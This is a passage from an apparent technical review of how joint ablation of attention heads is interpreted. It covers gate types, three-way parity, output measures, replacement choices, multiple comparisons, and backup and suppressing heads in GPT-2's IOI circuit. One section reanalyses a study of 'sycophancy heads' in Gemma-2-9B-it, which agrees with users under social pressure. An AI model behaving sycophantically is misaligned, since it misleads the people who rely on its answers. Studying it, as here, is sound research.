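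If the search that corrupts keeps many more connections than the search that restores, ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues deal with this by keeping the two circuits about the same size. But two circuits of equal size always have equally many connections outside their overlap, so the method must then return as many AND connections as OR connections, whatever the model contains. The number of connections of each type is therefore weak evidence about the model.

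They also claim that any circuit is a combination of these three gates, which seems too strong. In the suppressor example from the first table, corrupting either head changes the output, and so does restoring the writer. Restoring the suppressor alone does nothing, because it has nothing to cancel. The rule would label the writer's connection ADDER and the suppressor's connection AND, even though the interaction is +0.8.

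Restoring whole heads causes a different error with chains, which then look like ADDERs. B's clean output already contains what A supplied, so restoring B brings back its 1.5 even while A is still corrupted. Restoring A brings back the full 2, provided B needs nothing else from the clean text. Both heads therefore pass both tests. Restoring a single head is still useful, because it distinguishes a chain from two parallel heads that feed an AND gate, which can have the same four ablation scores.

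Chen and colleagues report that their combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary circuits do, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. The theory is the useful part for interpreting joint ablation.

### Three inputs that only work together

Pairs can also mislead when the computation takes three inputs. For example, the correct output of a task might be the parity (XOR) of three random bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If any bit is replaced with a coin flip, the output is right half the time, whatever the other two are, so the expected output is ½ unless all three bits are present.

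Aghilar and colleagues base their theorem on this example. For two of the bits, with the third missing, the presence interaction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} = 0$$

The whole effect is in the three-way term, which is +½ when the right output is 1 and −½ when it is 0. A pair index's value depends on how the index handles that term. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices, computed up to triples, assign that term to the triple and give every pair a score of zero, although the task requires all three bits. Aghilar and colleagues call such indices faithful.

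The Shapley interaction index instead averages the pair's interaction over contexts. This interaction is 0 when the third bit is missing and ±½ when it is present, so the index is ±¼. The sign depends only on whether the correct output for that input is 1 or 0, not on whether the bits are redundant or work together. The Shapley-Taylor index, cut off at pairs, is ±⅙.

So a pairwise score of zero doesn't show that two components work separately. Ablating from the intact model still detects an interaction here, though the theorem might suggest otherwise. Suppose we measure damage as the rise in the output's squared error. The error is 0 with all three bits present and ½ in every other condition. Ablating either one or two bits therefore does ½ of damage, and the interaction for every pair is ½ − ½ − ½ = −½, the sub-additive pattern of an AND gate. The four runs cannot show that a third bit is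 involved. The zeros come from contexts where that bit is already missing, and methods that ablate many heads at random make a large share of their runs in such contexts.

Aghilar and colleagues state that this is an exact result about one minimal example, not an impossibility proof for all tasks. It applies where single heads and pairs have no effect and effects first appear in triples. Trained language models probably don't contain many groups of heads that fit this condition exactly, but a weaker version, with a small pair effect and a large three-way effect, seems quite possible.

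### One computation in two sets of coordinates

The interaction also depends on what the experimenter treats as a unit. Erramilli shows this with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers and labels the directions in the residual stream that hold each program variable. Because the program is known, an experimenter can describe the same computation in different coordinates and compare.

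Two of the programs detect an A followed directly by a B in sequences made of the symbols A, B and C. The compiled model has a coordinate for the finished detector, so an additive model using all the coordinates predicts the detector with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 1.0 on held-out data. Erramilli then kept only the coordinates available before the compiled model forms the conjunction, such as "the previous token is A" and "the current token is B". The additive model then explained only about half of the variance. Adding products of pairs of these coordinates brought R² back to 1.0, and the fit identified the correct product, previous-token-A times current-token-B.

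The figure of one half is about what one would expect. If the three symbols are equally common and independent, the detector is on in 1/9 of cases, so its variance is 1/9 × 8/9 = 8/81. The best additive prediction adds ⅓ for each ingredient present and has a variance of 4/81, which is exactly half of the detector's variance, and the interaction accounts for the other half.

Predicting the detector well doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Erramilli also intervened on the residual stream just before the output. Ablating the detector's coordinates lowered the R² of the output from 1.00 to about −0.05 in one program and −0.51 in the other. A negative R² means the output was worse than always guessing the average. Writing back the additive reconstruction raised it only to about 0.55, while writing back the version with pair products restored it to 1.00. In one of the programs, the additive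 version had reconstructed the detector's coordinates with an R² of 0.93, but most of that came from the common case where the pattern is absent, and the output depends on the rare case where it is present.

Attention heads are only one way to divide a model into units. If two heads carry the two ingredients and a later neuron combines them, ablating the heads can give the AND pattern. If one head carries the finished detector and another adds an unrelated term to the logits, ablating those two can give perfectly additive damage, even though the model computed a conjunction earlier. Erramilli's programs are tiny, and the interventions come at the very end of the model, where no downstream computation can complicate their effects. Still, one clear case is enough to show that "additive" and "interactive" describe a computation relative to a set of units.

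### When the inference does go through

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a disease is more common than expected among people with two particular risk factors, and they want to know whether the factors act through one mechanism. *Marginal Structural Models for Sufficient Cause Interactions* (VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins, 2010) defines a sufficient cause interaction as a case where a particular causal mechanism requires two or more specific causes to operate. A sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome.

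Let D₁₁ be 1 if a given person gets the outcome when both causes are present, and 0 if not. D₁₀ and D₀₁ are the same for one cause alone, and D₀₀ for neither. If D₁₁ = 1 while D₁₀ = D₀₁ = 0, then any account of how this person gets the outcome has to include a mechanism that requires both causes. Nobody can observe this directly, because each person lives through only one of the four conditions. Averages over groups can still prove that such people exist. VanderWeele and Robins (2008), in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*, derive conditions for this that hold even when a cause helps some people and harms others. For two causes the condition is

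$$E[D_{11}] - E[D_{10}] - E[D_{01}] > 0$$

For a single person, D₁₁ − D₁₀ − D₀₁ can be positive only if D₁₁ is 1 and the other two are 0. If the average across people is positive, at least one such person must exist.

A second condition is easier to meet:

$$E[D_{11}] - E[D_{10}] - E[D_{01}] + E[D_{00}] > 0$$

It requires monotonicity, meaning that neither cause prevents the outcome in anyone. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* uses this form for treatments, with survival as the outcome. Without monotonicity, it proves much less. For example, someone who dies with B alone but survives with A alone, with both treatments, and with neither adds 1 to the sum, even though they don't need both treatments to survive.

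To apply this to a model, let the outcome be a correct answer and the causes be the presence of heads A and B. The left side of the monotone condition is then the presence interaction, −I(AB). So if neither head ever turns a right answer into a wrong one, sub-additive damage to accuracy proves that some prompts require both heads. By the same reasoning, super-additive damage proves that either head is enough on some prompts.

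The conditions also give a minimum for how many prompts require both heads. Suppose accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 40% without A, 30% without B and 25% without both. Since 90 − 40 − 30 = 20, at least 20% of the prompts require both heads, even without assuming monotonicity. If monotonicity holds, the minimum rises to 45%, but assuming it would be unwise in a circuit with suppressing heads.

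Failing the test does not rule out prompts that require both heads, because prompts where either head suffices can cancel them out in the average. *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2006) notes that its conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The argument also works only if the outcome is either 0 or 1. With a graded score such as the logit difference, a positive average does not imply that any prompt has the AND pattern. To apply the argument to such a score, one would first have to choose a cutoff and count the prompts above it.

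Researchers who work on models have a large advantage over epidemiologists here, because they can run the model on the same prompt under all four conditions. They can skip the inequality and count the prompts that the model gets right when intact and wrong when either head is missing. They don't have to assume monotonicity or worry, as epidemiologists do, that people with both risk factors also differ in some other way. The four runs behind any reported interaction already contain these counts, so publishing them next to the average would take little work.

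Even perfect counts leave the mechanism open. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, notes that the data put bounds on the parameters of the sufficient-cause model but don't determine them. Running all four conditions settles which prompts require both heads, but several kinds of wiring produce the same result. A neuron may respond only when both heads write to it, head B may pass on what head A supplies, or the two heads may work independently. For example, if the wrong name leads by 1.5 logits when both heads are missing, and each head adds 1 to the right name's logit, the model answers correctly only when both are present. The heads' contributions simply add up, so the AND comes entirely from scoring the answer as right or wrong.

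## Interactions created by the output measure and by the ablation

Scoring answers as right or wrong can make additive heads look interactive. So can smoother output measures and the ablation itself. Experimenters can easily check for most of these effects, often with runs they already have.

### Probability

Suppose two heads each add 3 logits to the right name's lead over the wrong name, and no other token has a chance. Their effects on the lead add up exactly. The probability of the right name is the logistic function of that lead, 1/(1 + e^(−lead)), and the interaction in probability depends on how large the lead is in the intact model:

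| Lead in the intact model | Probability, intact | One head ablated | Both ablated | Interaction I(AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.36 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.01 | −0.50 |

In a very confident model, the first ablation removes little of the probability, so the two heads look like substitutes. If the model is less confident, the first ablation removes most of the probability, and the same heads look like an AND. Scoring the same four runs by the logit difference controls for this and gives an interaction of zero in every row.

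### KL divergence

Many studies prefer KL divergence because it covers the whole vocabulary and doesn't require a right answer. It has a similar problem, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change.

Let *d* be the vector of changes that an ablation makes to the logits, with one entry per token, and let *p* be the intact model's probabilities. For small changes,

$$KL \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

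Here *F* is the Fisher information matrix, and dᵀFd is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. Only the variance matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Now take two heads whose effects on the logits are purely additive, so that ablating both changes the logits by d₁ + d₂. If K₁ and K₂ are the divergences from ablating each head alone, the joint divergence is

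$$K_{12} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(d_1 + d_2)^\top F (d_1 + d_2) = K_1 + K_2 + d_1^\top F d_2$$

The last term depends on whether the two ablations push the same tokens in the same direction. Define cos θ as d₁ᵀFd₂ divided by 2√(K₁K₂). This is the correlation between the two sets of logit changes, again weighted by probability. The ratio of joint to summed damage is then

$$\frac{K_{12}}{K_1 + K_2} \approx 1 + 2\cos\theta\,\frac{\sqrt{K_1 K_2}}{K_1 + K_2}$$

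The fraction on the right is at most ½, which it reaches when K₁ = K₂. Two heads with no interaction in the logits can therefore give any ratio from 0 to 2. The ratio is 2 if their ablations change the logits identically, 0 if the changes cancel, and 1 if they are uncorrelated.

The same limits apply to divergences averaged over many prompts, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For *n* heads, the upper limit is *n*. A weaker ablation doesn't narrow the limits either, because the joint divergence and the separate ones all shrink by the same factor.

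### The sycophancy heads

Jain and colleagues used KL divergence to measure the effect of ablating pairs of attention heads. They had Gemma-2-9B-it play several personas in 948 situations that put it under social pressure, and ablated heads under each persona. They report pairs for a persona who agrees with people to keep relations warm, and call three of the pairs synergistic and three strongly redundant.

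The derivation above and the last column of this table are worked out here and do not come from their paper. That column gives the correlation that two purely additive heads would need to produce the reported ratio.

| Heads | Joint KL | Sum of separate KLs | Ratio | Label in the paper | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 | Synergistic | 0.7 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 | Synergistic | 0.6 |
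| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 | Synergistic | 0.5 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 | Strongly redundant | −0.8 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 | Strongly redundant | −0.7 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 | Strongly redundant | −0.8 |

Calculating the correlations requires the separate KL of each head. The sums in the table overlap enough to recover it for heads 22.9 (about 0.0095), 22.3 (about 0.0085), 26.6 (about 0.0025) and 18.5 (about 0.0065). For heads 22.10 and 22.11, the calculation uses the split in the paper's list of single ablations.

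All six ratios lie in the range that addition alone can produce. The correlations among heads 22.9, 22.3 and 18.5 are also compatible with one another, so one simple account covers all three: ablating 22.9 and ablating 22.3 push the logits in much the same direction, and ablating 18.5 pushes them in roughly the opposite direction.

Jain and colleagues conclude that heads 22.9, 22.3 and 26.6 form "a cooperative PA circuit" (PA is their abbreviation for the persona). Heads 22.9 and 22.3 are in the same layer, so any cooperation between them would have to happen downstream of both, and the ratio of 1.74 doesn't show that this happens.

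If either of two heads can replace the other, ablating both should do more damage than the sum of ablating each alone, as in the OR arrangement. The low ratios therefore also conflict with their description of 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as mutually substitutable backups. The joint KL for 22.9 and 18.5 is less than half the KL for 22.9 alone, so ablating 18.5 must undo much of the change caused by ablating 22.9, which looks more like two heads with opposing effects.

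The published figures also leave some doubt about the additive account. The paper's list of single ablations gives 0.008 for head 22.9 and 0.007 for head 22.3, which add up to 0.015, not the 0.018 in the table. With a sum of 0.015, the ratio would be about 2.1, slightly above the additive limit of 2, though rounding in the published figures would still allow a value just below 2. The sums in the table agree with each other, so they are probably the right ones. The formula is also an approximation, and a few prompts with large changes could account for much of the average.

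This doesn't refute the circuit, because a real joint computation could also produce a ratio of 1.74. The published numbers can't distinguish the two explanations, but the logits from the four runs could. Jain and colleagues would need to compute d₁₂ − d₁ − d₂, the difference between the joint logit change and the sum of the individual changes, and compare its size with that of d₁₂. They wouldn't need new runs if they saved the logits.

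The same applies to their larger groups. For ten heads with additive effects, the ratio can lie anywhere from 0 to 10, so the value of 0.963, which they call approximately additive, is not evidence that the heads act independently. For a group of six heads, they found ratios of 0.17 to 0.24 and concluded that the heads compensate for each other, but heads that push the logits in opposite directions could also produce these ratios.

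### Answers that flip

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. They showed a model an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked in separate runs what colour strawberries usually are and what colour the one in the picture was. They kept only the images for which the model answered both questions correctly. To choose heads, they copied each head's output from the run with one question into the run with the other, and measured how far the logits moved towards the first question's answer. They then ablated the chosen heads to see whether the model's answer about the usual colour changed from "red" to "blue".

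In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL, they chose 21 heads in this way. Ablating all 21 flipped the answer on 145 of 212 images (68.4%). Ablating the most effective single head they list flipped only 9.4%. Of the 145 flipped answers, 85.5% did not flip under any single-head ablation.

Lietzow and colleagues treat the 85.5% as a measure of compensation and redundancy, but the same result could arise without any head responding to the loss of another. They report that single ablations that don't flip the answer still cut the lead of "red" over "blue" by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Suppose that ablating each of 21 heads cuts the lead by 0.5 logits, and that these effects add. A lead of 3 logits would survive the ablation of any five heads, but ablating all 21 would cut it by 10.5 logits and flip the answer.

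In the 3-billion-parameter version of PaliGemma, only 35.3% of the flips caused by ablating the group could not be produced by ablating any single head, and ablating head 15.7 alone flipped 58.7% of the answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the amount of redundancy depends on the architecture. That may be true, but a few heads with effects that are large relative to the lead would produce the same contrast. One could test this by adding up the drops in the lead from the single ablations on each image and comparing the total with the drop from the joint ablation. If they match, the heads are additive and the flips come from the threshold.

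Keeping only correct answers also hides some interactions. When every answer starts out right, no ablation can improve the score, so a suppressing head can never show negative damage. Measuring changes in the lead avoids this problem, because the lead can rise as well as fall.

### Layer normalisation

Even the logit difference isn't a plain sum of what the heads write, because layer normalisation first divides the stream by its overall size.

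Suppose the stream has 3 units in the direction that favours the right name. Head A writes 4 units in a second direction, head B writes 12 in a third, and the three directions are at right angles. The stream's length is √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. Leaving constants aside, the logit difference is 3/13, or 0.23. It is 0.24 without A, 0.60 without B and 1 without both. The interaction is therefore −0.39, even though neither head writes anything in the direction that favours the right name. Single heads rarely make up so much of the stream, so the effect is normally much smaller.

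Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, puts a limit on it for RMS normalisation, a common variant that skips subtracting the mean. The strength of its non-linearity, measured by its second derivative, is at most

$$\frac{6\,\|\gamma\|_\infty\,\rho^2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the number of entries in the stream, γ holds the learned scales, and ρ is roughly one over the typical size of an entry. Doubling the stream's size cuts this limit to a quarter. Normalisation therefore matters most where the stream is small or where the ablated heads make up a large share of it.

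The normalised stream then goes to the MLP, which adds non-linearity of its own. In a companion paper, Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works this out for a head and the MLP in the same layer. If *r* is the stream before normalisation, η is what the head wrote, and *g* stands for normalisation followed by the MLP, then ablating the head alone changes the MLP's output by

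$$g(r - \eta) - g(r) = -Dg(r)\,\eta + \text{remainder}$$

Here Dg(r) is the matrix of first derivatives, and the remainder grows with the square of the size of η. Ablating the MLP as well removes this change along with the MLP's output, so the four runs show an interaction.

In real models the result is hard to predict. Khemais ablated a head and an MLP from the IOI circuits for three different prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The interactions ranged from 6.6% to 32.7% of the total damage from ablating each component separately. He looked for a rule that would predict their sign and found none.

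He also split the interactions in small purpose-trained transformers into a part arising within each ablated layer and a part arising between layers. Over 1,440 measurements, the median sizes were 0.31 logits for the within-layer part and 0.59 for the between-layer part, but only 0.30 for the total, because the two parts often cancelled. In one configuration with two heads, the median was 3.85 for the within-layer part and 0.11 for the total.

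To control for normalisation, researchers can record each layer's divisor in the intact run and reuse it in the other three runs. If the interaction disappears, it came from the change of scale. Reused divisors are unnatural too, so this result should accompany the ordinary one, not replace it.

### What replaces the head's output

An ablation replaces a head's output with another value, which later components read. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage this causes. Deletion is the loss of the information the head carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may be inconsistent with the other heads' outputs and produce activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the head contributes, but the measured damage includes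 both.

To reduce spoofing, optimal ablation replaces a head's output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. Gradient descent finds this constant, starting from the head's average output. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. Resampling, for instance, uses the head's output on another, randomly chosen prompt, so its damage is an average over many constants and can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

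Li and Janson compared the methods on attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They also included counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. They consider this the best of the older methods when a suitable sentence exists.

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual damage |
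|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times the damage of the best constant, and the excess is all spoofing. This is a serious problem for measuring interactions, because I(AB) is a small difference between damage measurements that may consist mostly of spoofing. Two zeroed heads might disrupt the same later component, and if that disruption has a limit, the damage would look sub-additive. Or the model might still work with one strange input but fail with two, and the damage would look super-additive.

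In the sycophancy study, Jain and colleagues divide the KL from zero ablation by the KL from mean ablation for several heads. Under the warm persona, the ratio is 10.8 for head 22.10, 2.59 for 22.3 and 1.32 for 22.9. A high ratio means that the average replaces the head's output fairly well, and that most of the damage from zeroing comes from losing the constant part of that output. Jain and colleagues instead take a high ratio to mean that the head carries information the average can't replace. The pair ratios would probably also change under mean ablation, since the KL for the three heads changes by such different factors.

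Joint ablation involves two choices that single ablation doesn't. With resampling, both replacements can come from the same prompt, so that they are consistent with each other but wrong for the original prompt, or from different prompts, in which case they may contradict each other. This choice affects D(AB) but not D(A) or D(B), so it directly affects the interaction. With optimal constants, the experimenter can keep the two constants fitted for the single ablations or fit a new pair for the joint one. Refitting can only lower the joint damage, which pushes the interaction towards sub-additivity. It would also require a separate fit for each of the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small.

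Optimal ablation isn't neutral either, since its constant is fitted to the task and may favor the answer that is most often right. A practical control is to run the four conditions with several replacements, including at least one real activation from another prompt, and to trust a pair's interaction only if its sign is the same for all of them. Agreement between zero and mean ablation alone is weaker evidence, because the head may never produce either value.

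### Interaction terms inside activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a specific corrupted text, so it is an activation the model actually produces. But this doesn't remove interactions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual patching score for a single head already contains an interaction.

The usual score is the drop from corrupting the head in a clean run. It differs from the rise, the effect of restoring the head in a corrupted run, by

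$$\text{INT} = \text{drop} - \text{rise}$$

This is the presence interaction between the head and everything else the change of text affects. Name mover 9.9 in the IOI circuit has a rise of 2.575, the largest of all 144 heads, but a drop of only 0.294, because its interaction term is −2.281. A researcher who only corrupts clean runs would rank it twelfth. Induction head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern, with a rise of 0.020, though it ranks second by drop. In the corrupted texts all the names are different, so the head has no repeated name to detect until the rest of the run is clean as well.

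Patching two heads together adds another term, which equals the damage interaction I(AB) from the four runs. This term can't be calculated from the single-head terms.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what makes the single-head term large. If the output is a smooth function of the stream, then

$$\text{INT} = \delta_{\text{head}}^\top \, \bar{H} \, \delta_{\text{rest}}$$

where δ_head and δ_rest are the changes that the new text causes in the head's output and in everything that bypasses it, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. The term vanishes if either change is zero or if the output is linear over that range. To test this, they moved the patched output of six IOI heads gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The term grew roughly in proportion to the distance. It was negative for name mover 9.9 and positive for S-inhibition head 8.6.

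The choice of corrupted text therefore matters a great deal. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by drop and by rise gave almost the same order when the corrupted text changed a single word from singular to plural (rank correlation 0.996) or swapped the two names in an IOI sentence (0.919). When the corrupted text used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

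Choosing the closest text suppresses interactions partly by leaving the relevant computation intact. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26, because the sentence still contained a repeated name and the heads' computation hardly changed. Finding little interaction with such a text is therefore weak evidence that the heads don't depend on one another.

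For a related reason, a method that works well on compiled models may not have been tested on interactions at all. In 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, the interaction term was practically zero for every component and input tested. Tracr keeps each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, which trained models don't do.

To test whether an interaction depends on how far ablation moves the activations, one can replace only a fraction *t* of each head's output and vary *t*. If the model responds smoothly, halving *t* for both heads should cut their interaction in the logits to about a quarter, while the damage from ablating each head separately falls only by about half. An interaction that appears suddenly near full replacement may result from the extreme activations rather than the model's normal operation, although backup heads can also produce this pattern as *t* increases.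 This check doesn't work with KL ratios, because for additive heads they stay the same however small *t* becomes.

### Averages over unlike prompts

The average interaction can come from a small part of the prompt set. A pair with an interaction of +4 on 5% of the prompts and zero on the rest has the same average, +0.2, as a pair with +0.2 on every prompt. The first pair's interaction probably reflects a special mechanism for some kind of sentence, and a general description of that pair would be wrong for the other 95% of the prompts.

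Mixing easy and hard prompts is especially risky when the measure is probability. The first table in this section shows that the same additive pair can score +0.36 when the model is confident and −0.50 when it is less confident. The average over a mixed set therefore depends mostly on how difficult the prompts are.

The sycophancy prompts combine eight kinds of setting with eight kinds of pressure, and Jain and colleagues found that the heads associated with the warm persona were most active in emotionally charged personal situations. Their pair ratios pool all these prompts. The circuit found can vary even between prompts for a single narrow task. When Khemais searched for IOI circuits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five sentences with different names, only one of the 18 components, head 25.9, appeared in all five circuits, and 16 appeared in three or fewer.

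Ratios of joint to summed damage are more misleading if the experimenter computes one for each prompt and then averages them. Suppose one prompt has a summed damage of 1.0 and a joint damage of 1.0, while another has 0.1 and 0.5. The two ratios average 3, but the total joint damage divided by the total summed damage is only 1.36. The average is higher because it gives both prompts equal weight, and the second prompt's small summed damage makes its ratio large.

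Plotting the interaction for every prompt reveals all of these cases. It also helps to split the prompts in advance, by template or by the size of the intact model's lead, and check whether each group shows the effect. Differences between prompts also matter for mean ablation, because a head's average output over unlike prompts may not resemble its output on any of them.

### The strongest pairs out of thousands

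GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads. If no pair interacted and the measurement errors were independent and roughly normal, the highest score in a search over all of them would still typically be nearly four standard errors above zero. A score that high would be strong evidence of an interaction in an experiment planned to test only that pair.

Real interactions look too strong after such a search as well. If the true interactions are normally distributed around zero with variance τ², and the measurement error has variance σ², then the expected result on new prompts is

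$$\text{retest} = \text{observed} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

When the two variances are equal, the top pairs should lose about half their apparent interaction. The experimenter should therefore choose the pairs on one set of prompts and report their size on another.

Patterns noticed after the fact also need to be tested on new configurations. In his companion paper, Khemais had found that the size of the interaction cleanly separated 14 ablation configurations into those that his idealised model described well and those that it didn't. The same cutoff failed to separate 25 more configurations from the same networks, but the size of the interaction still had a strong negative correlation (−0.83) with the quality of the model's predictions.

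Lietzow and colleagues' selection of heads was more stable. They repeated it on four fifths of the images, five times for each of five models, and got exactly the original set in 19 of the 25 attempts. A fresh search on a different collection of odd images recovered most or all of the original heads, ranging from 20 of 24 to 12 of 12 depending on the model. This is good evidence that the selection does not just reflect chance features of one dataset. But they selected single heads, and there are far fewer single heads than pairs to choose from. In each dataset, they also measured the flips on the same images they had used to choose the heads, so the retests support the identity of the heads better than the exact flip rates.

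Testing on new prompts can't reveal a bias that recurs on every prompt, such as the effect of layer normalisation. To detect one, the experimenter needs to compare the candidate pair with random pairs from the same two layers, whose heads do similar damage to the candidate's heads when ablated separately, using the same replacement and output measure. If the random pairs show interactions as large as the candidate's, the candidate's interaction needs no special explanation. Jain and colleagues made this kind of comparison for directions in the residual stream, where they also removed random directions, but they report none for their six pairs of heads. The 96 heads they ablated form 4,560 pairs, so they had many to choose from.

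Comparing a candidate pair with random pairs won't catch every artefact, though. Two additive heads that push the logits in the same direction will have a high KL ratio, and most random pairs will not, because they push in unrelated directions. The candidate pair would then pass the test despite being additive. With KL divergence, the random pairs also have to match the candidate in the correlation between the two heads' logit changes, and anyone who has computed that correlation can check directly whether the logit changes add.

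## Backup heads and suppressing heads

An interaction between two heads can pass all of these checks and still come from compensation rather than cooperation. Removing a head changes the input to later components, and their outputs often change in ways that make up for part of the loss. This effect, called self-repair, makes a single ablation look nearly harmless, and it makes the damage super-additive when the experimenter also removes the compensating component.

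### How researchers found self-repair

Wang and colleagues first reported compensation for ablated heads in 2022, when they described the backup heads in the IOI circuit. They also noticed that the negative name movers pushed against the correct name less after the name movers were ablated. One possible explanation for such compensation was dropout, which switches off random units at each training step and so favors networks with redundant parts.

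In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in models trained without dropout. When they ablated a whole attention layer while a model recalled facts, another attention layer compensated. Only a few later layers responded to any one ablation. They also found that late MLPs lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, so suppression isn't limited to attention heads.

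Later that year, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained how the suppressing heads contribute to self-repair. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to an earlier token that the model is already about to predict, and lowers that token's logit. On an IOI prompt, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so 10.7 lowers the logit less. This counts as self-repair even though 10.7 never supports the right answer.

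Backup heads attend less to the names while the name movers are writing "Mary". When the name movers are ablated, the backups attend to the names more and copy them. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair after a name-mover ablation to the two suppressing heads, 10.7 and 11.10. They also tested whether the backups respond only to the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". That direction did not fully account for the effect, so it is still partly unclear what the backups detect.

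The results above concerned a narrow task or whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of Pythia-1B's training data. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the correct token's logit. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by that amount, so a smaller drop means that other components compensated. To avoid measuring noise, they tested each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, so the logit usually still fell.

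Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which scales up the remaining contributions when ablation removes a large one. They traced another part to a few MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

### Removing groups of heads from the IOI circuit

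Erramilli measured how strongly the IOI circuit's three name movers, eight backups and two suppressing heads depend on each other as groups. He removed whole groups and recorded how much the logit difference fell.

| Groups removed | Name movers alone | Other group alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and backups (one prompt template) | 0.463 | 0.350 | 1.869 | +1.06 |
| Name movers and suppressing heads (average of eight prompt conditions) | 0.304 | −2.270 | −0.136 | +1.83 |

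The first row shows the pattern expected of a backup. Removing the backups lowers performance by 0.350 when the name movers are present, and by 1.869 − 0.463 = 1.406, about four times as much, when the name movers have already been removed.

In the second row, removing the suppressing heads raises the logit difference by 2.270. If the effects were additive, removing the name movers as well would leave a gain of 1.966, but the actual gain is 0.136. With the name movers gone, the suppressing heads have little left to suppress, and removing them raises the logit difference by only 0.440.

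By the same measurements, removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.304 when the suppressing heads are present and by 2.134 when they are absent, a sevenfold difference. The name movers therefore look dispensable largely because the suppressing heads suppress less once the name movers are gone. The distortion is even worse with zero ablation. The published figures imply that removing the name movers alone raises the average logit difference by about 0.1, so the three heads that write the right answer would appear mildly harmful.

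The largest interaction in the circuit is therefore between name movers and suppressing heads, which work against each other. Averaged over the same eight conditions, the interaction between name movers and backups is about 1.08, well below the 1.83 for name movers and suppressing heads. The order was the same in every condition, with both mean and zero ablation. Group size doesn't explain the difference, since there are only 6 pairs of a name mover and a suppressing head but 24 of a name mover and a backup.

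Erramilli also tested which interactions help to predict the damage from 239 partial ablations of the three groups. A model that only added the groups' effects was off by 0.386 logits on average. An interaction term for name movers and backups barely reduced the error, to 0.377, while one for name movers and suppressing heads reduced it to 0.259. The backup term helped so little partly because most of the partial ablations left enough heads in place that the backups didn't matter much. The test used one template and only mean ablation, and it doesn't show which individual heads interact.

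McDougall and colleagues attributed only 39% of the repair to the suppressing heads, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with these results. They added up changes in each head's own contribution to the logits, while the group ablations also include effects that pass through later heads and layer normalisation. Neither figure is a general estimate of how much self-repair comes from suppression.

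### In what sense opposing heads compute jointly

The OR and suppression arrangements both produce super-additive damage, so telling backup heads from suppressing heads requires comparing how each group's effect changes when the name movers are ablated. The backup heads' effect grows, while the suppressing heads' effect shrinks.

Heads that oppose each other can still compute jointly. If how strongly head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" depends on the name movers' output, then its contribution can't be worked out without theirs. Together, the heads compute how strongly the model should favour "Mary", since the choice between "Mary" and "John" has already been made earlier in the model. This fits Wang and colleagues' guess that the suppressing heads hedge against confident mistakes.

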